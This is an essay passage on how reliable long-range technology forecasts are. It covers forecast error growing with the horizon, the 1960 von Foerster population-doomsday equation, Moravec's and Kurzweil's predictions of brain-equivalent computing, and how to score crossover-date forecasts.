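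Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if production slowed, and that matters for a crossover date. While the capacity of AI chips sold grew 3.3-fold a year, performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold. By Wright's law, each doubling of total production therefore cuts the cost by about 21%. If growth in spending on chips slowed to 3% a year, performance per dollar would keep improving at the same rate under Moore's law, and capacity would double every 19 months. Under Wright's law, slower production would also slow the improvement, and capacity would double only about every 16 years. Forty doublings would take 65 years under Moore's law and more than 600 under Wright's. This probably exaggerates the difference, because makers of AI chips also learn from making other chips. But data from a period of steady growth can't show which law would hold after the growth slows.

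### How errors grow with the horizon

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) used tests of trend extrapolation to develop a formula for the size of the forecast error. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each one, they took six years of data, extended the average yearly change and compared the result with actual costs up to 20 years later. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts.

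They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a steady trend plus a random shock each year:

log cost this year = log cost last year + trend + shock

If a shortage makes a chip 20% more expensive than the trend implies, later changes in the model start from that higher price, with no tendency to return to the old trend line. Shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they extend, even if the forecaster knows the trend exactly.

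In practice the forecaster has to estimate the trend from m yearly changes. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the average squared error in the logarithm of the cost after τ years is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

In the last bracket, τ comes from accumulating shocks, and τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated trend, which the forecast repeats every year. A longer record reduces only the second term. The fraction (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for estimating K as well, and it is close to 1 for a long record.

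Actual squared errors were about twice what this formula gives, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well by assuming that 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change. They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but over longer periods progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The table applies the adjusted formula to transistors, for which K is 0.24. An error of "3-fold" means the forecast is typically too high or too low by a factor of three. About a third of errors would be larger than the figures shown.

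| Years ahead | Typical error with 16 years of data | Typical error with 60 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4-fold | 3-fold |
| 20 | 10-fold | 6-fold |
| 40 | 63-fold | 15-fold |
| 80 | 2,100-fold | 97-fold |
| 160 | 2.4 million-fold | 3,400-fold |

About 60 years of data support Moore's law, and Kurian extrapolates it for 160 years. The typical error is 3,400-fold, which is 11.7 doublings, or 23 years at his two-year doubling time. Nearly three-quarters of the squared error comes from uncertainty about the trend rather than from future shocks.

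Farmer and Lafond also show how to estimate the chance that one technology will have overtaken another by a given year, which is the same problem as estimating a crossover date. In their example, solar panels start at three times the price of a rival and get about 10% cheaper every year, while the rival's price has no trend. The two prices are expected to cross after 11 years. Larger fluctuations in the rival's price don't change that date, but they spread the probability over more years.

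The same method gives a range for Kurian's date. If life's total is fixed and computers need exactly 80 doublings, there is a two-in-three chance that catching up will take 139 to 187 years and a 95% chance that it will take roughly 125 to 220. Kurian's stated uncertainty of 3% amounts to only five years.

### What the formula leaves out

Even that range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the underlying trend never changes. If computing doubled every two years for 40 years and every four years after that, 80 doublings would take 280 years, well outside the 95% range. Farmer and Lafond did not model such changes, although some occurred in their data and added to the errors they measured. They tested forecasts mainly up to 20 years ahead, an eighth of Kurian's horizon. They also note that computing has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be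 a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

Clock speed shows how wrong an extrapolation can be when a trend breaks. Extending its growth from 1971 to 2004 would have put the fastest desktop chips at about 650 billion cycles per second in 2024, about a hundred times what they reached. A forecaster in 2004 would have been very confident in this projection, with 33 years of good data behind it. If clock speed was as volatile as other technologies that improve at that rate, the formula gives a typical error of about 5.5-fold and less than a 1% chance of a shortfall this large.

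The choice of technologies also makes forecasting look easier than it is. The 13 that Farmer and Lafond left out include crude oil, maize and nuclear power, whose cost rose about 14% a year over the 20 years in their data. Leaving them out makes sense in a study of technologies that improve, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will improve.

### Infinite population in November 2026

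Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot at the University of Illinois made the 1960 forecast. In most animals, crowding slows population growth. They suggested that humans differ because people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can develop better technology and grow faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the population follows a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date.

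They fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Since the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The typical gap between the curve and the data was only 7%.

The exact day was a joke, since 2026.87 falls on 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out that the published margin was five and a half years either way. The prediction was also explicitly conditional on growth continuing as before, and von Foerster's paper proposed that people prevent it by having little more than two children per family.

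The equation seemed to work for decades. In 1987, Umpleby published a letter titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The population then quickly fell behind. For mid-2024, the equation gives 76 billion people, while the actual number was 8.2 billion according to UN (2024) figures.

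Accounts differ on when the equation failed. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the divergence to the late 1970s, while the historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs quotes, dates it to about 1993. They probably differ because the growth rate departed from the equation well before the population did. By the equation, growth should have been 1.5% a year in 1960, 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1994. Actual growth peaked at over 2% in 1963 and had fallen below 1% by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (2026). The population grew faster than the equation required in the 1960s, and that early lead hid the later slowdown until the 1990s. Anyone following a crossover forecast should likewise watch the growth rate, because the total can stay on schedule for years after growth has weakened.

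According to Cohen, the equation failed because it did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. Earlier population data could not have revealed those choices, since most of them were still in the future.

The good fit did not rule out other dates. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) describes a study in which Johansen and Sornette used data up to 2000 to test curves where population becomes infinite in 2030, 2040 or 2050. With small changes in the exponent, all three dates fit. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonable fit with a date of about 2100.

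As reassurance, von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using their equation and the population data of his time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But these errors are measured against the paper's own predicted date, not against anything that happened. They show that the fitted date became more stable as data accumulated, but a stable date can still be wrong. Kurian's 14-year forecast for quantum computers could also be wrong, even though it hardly changes when he changes the starting total.

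Yakovenko finds that a single hyperbola fits only from about 1700 to 2000, not the whole two thousand years, because growth was much slower for a long period before that. He replaces the infinite value with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion in 2062. This is another extrapolation from a curve, and it already looks doubtful. The UN expects the population to keep growing to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko's decline would also require a net loss of 75 million people a year. Fewer people than that now die each year, so at the current number of deaths the population would not fall that fast even if no one were born.

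### Computers as powerful as a brain

Moravec and Kurzweil predicted when computers would match a human brain. Their forecasts combine claims about how fast machines would be, what they would cost and what they would be able to do.

Moravec changed his target several times. In Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he gives the history himself.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second needed | Kind of machine | Expected date |
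|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The first forecast depended on an Apollo-scale project that nobody started. The second was right about hardware. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) reports that the largest supercomputers could already perform a few trillion operations per second. But by then Moravec had raised the target a hundredfold, first by studying the retina more carefully and then by scaling up from the retina to the brain by volume instead of neuron count.

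The mid-1980s forecast came true early. By 2017, an Xbox that cost about $500 could perform 6 × 10^12 operations per second, so two of them exceeded the target at a tenth of the price.

Moravec's 1998 article predicted the $1,000 machine for the 2020s, which was about right for AI chips. An H100 at $30,000 provides about 3 × 10^13 operations per second for each $1,000. If performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023, $1,000 buys about 10^14 operations per second in 2026. These figures cover only the chip and count operations on 16-bit numbers, whereas Moravec had in mind a complete computer that handled longer numbers. An ordinary laptop is still well short of his target. On the other hand, $1,000 in 1998 bought about as much as $2,000 does today.

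Moravec was also wise not to rely on the newest trend. *Rise of the Robots* mentions an Apple laptop that cost $1,600 and performed 500 million instructions per second, so a $1,000 machine needed about 18 more doublings. In the late 1990s, computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, which would have put the crossover date at about 2017.

Kurzweil did assume acceleration, and his forecast missed by much more. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second, his figure for a brain, by about 2023. The H100 provided about 1/600 of that for the same money. If performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, chips will reach his target in about 2039.

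Predictions of ability are harder to judge. Moravec argued in 1998 that AI improves about as quickly as the hardware available to researchers, but he didn't expect human-level ability to arrive at the same time as the hardware for it. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that robots with computers of 10^14 instructions per second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Supercomputers passed that speed in the mid-2000s, and for years afterwards no AI came close to a person's general ability. By 2026, decades before his date, AI models could match experts at many kinds of intellectual work. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and language models can already do this, although his prediction about price was far off.

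Moravec's main mistake was about what people would pay for. He thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one human when human labor was so cheap, so AI would have to wait for $1,000 computers. Companies instead spent nearly $200 billion on AI chips in 2025. An expensive machine makes sense once millions of customers share the cost of training. Moravec had noted in the same article that a robot's training can be copied, and he imagined factory computers a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own that would train programs for many robots. At his estimate of the brain's computing speed, 32 years of life comes to about 10^23 operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

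So the date when hardware matched Moravec's figure for the brain was a poor guide to when AI would match human abilities. Any claim that something important will happen when computers equal the biosphere has the same problem. The link is even weaker there, because nobody has proposed a task that matching the biosphere's total would allow a machine to do, whereas Moravec's figure was meant to allow a robot to see and think.

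### Why long-range forecasts are hard to score

Famous forecasts are a poor sample, because people remember the spectacular failures and successes. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better evidence on forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises. Many forecasts are too vague to judge, and for others the facts needed to check them are hard to find. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are, and they tend to have weak incentives to be accurate. Usually nobody has made a simple baseline forecast for comparison, so it is unclear whether a correct prediction was difficult or obvious. The version on Open Philanthropy's website adds that most arguments for and against the feasibility of long-range forecasting rest on a few chosen examples.

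By these standards, crossover forecasts are precise about the year but nearly impossible to check. Census counts showed that the population in November 2026 was finite, but nobody counts the signals between microbes. Researchers in 2113 will know how much internet traffic there is, but they won't know whether it has overtaken microbial signaling unless they have measured that by then. If they revise the biological total, as Moravec revised his figure for the brain, the crossover date will change too.

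Researchers can check a forecast's growth rate before the forecast date arrives, and both Gillings and colleagues' storage forecast and the 2040 energy warning are already well off track. Authors could make such checks easier by publishing the machine total they expect after five, ten and twenty years, with a range for each.

### When extending a trend beats expert judgement

Over short periods, simple trend extrapolations have often been more accurate than experts' forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Experts can share the same information, copy one another or have a financial interest in the answer. A trend forecast avoids some of these biases, and its past errors are easy to measure.

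A forecaster can extend a trend correctly without knowing how engineers will sustain it, as Moravec did with computer chips. He recalls that experienced engineers warned in the mid-1970s that progress was about to end, because components were becoming too small to print accurately and chips would soon overheat. Similar warnings appeared in articles in 1996. The problems were real, but engineers solved enough of them for progress to continue, as Moravec had expected. He also expected new devices based on quantum interference to sustain it, but these have not replaced ordinary transistors.

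Experts forecast better when they can see that what has been driving a trend is running out. Moore saw this in 1975 and correctly predicted that the number of components on a chip would take longer to double.

Trends in cost may also be safer to extend than trends in total quantity. A cost can keep falling while the technology remains a small part of the economy, but a quantity that grows by a large percentage every year is soon limited by the size of its market. Besides their tested forecast of solar panel prices, Farmer and Lafond mention in the same paper that solar energy would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth simply continued. Electricity from all sources came to only about 18% of world energy production in 2025. Farmer and Lafond said they had not tested their method on quantities, but a crossover date depends on a quantity, the total amount of computing in the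 world.
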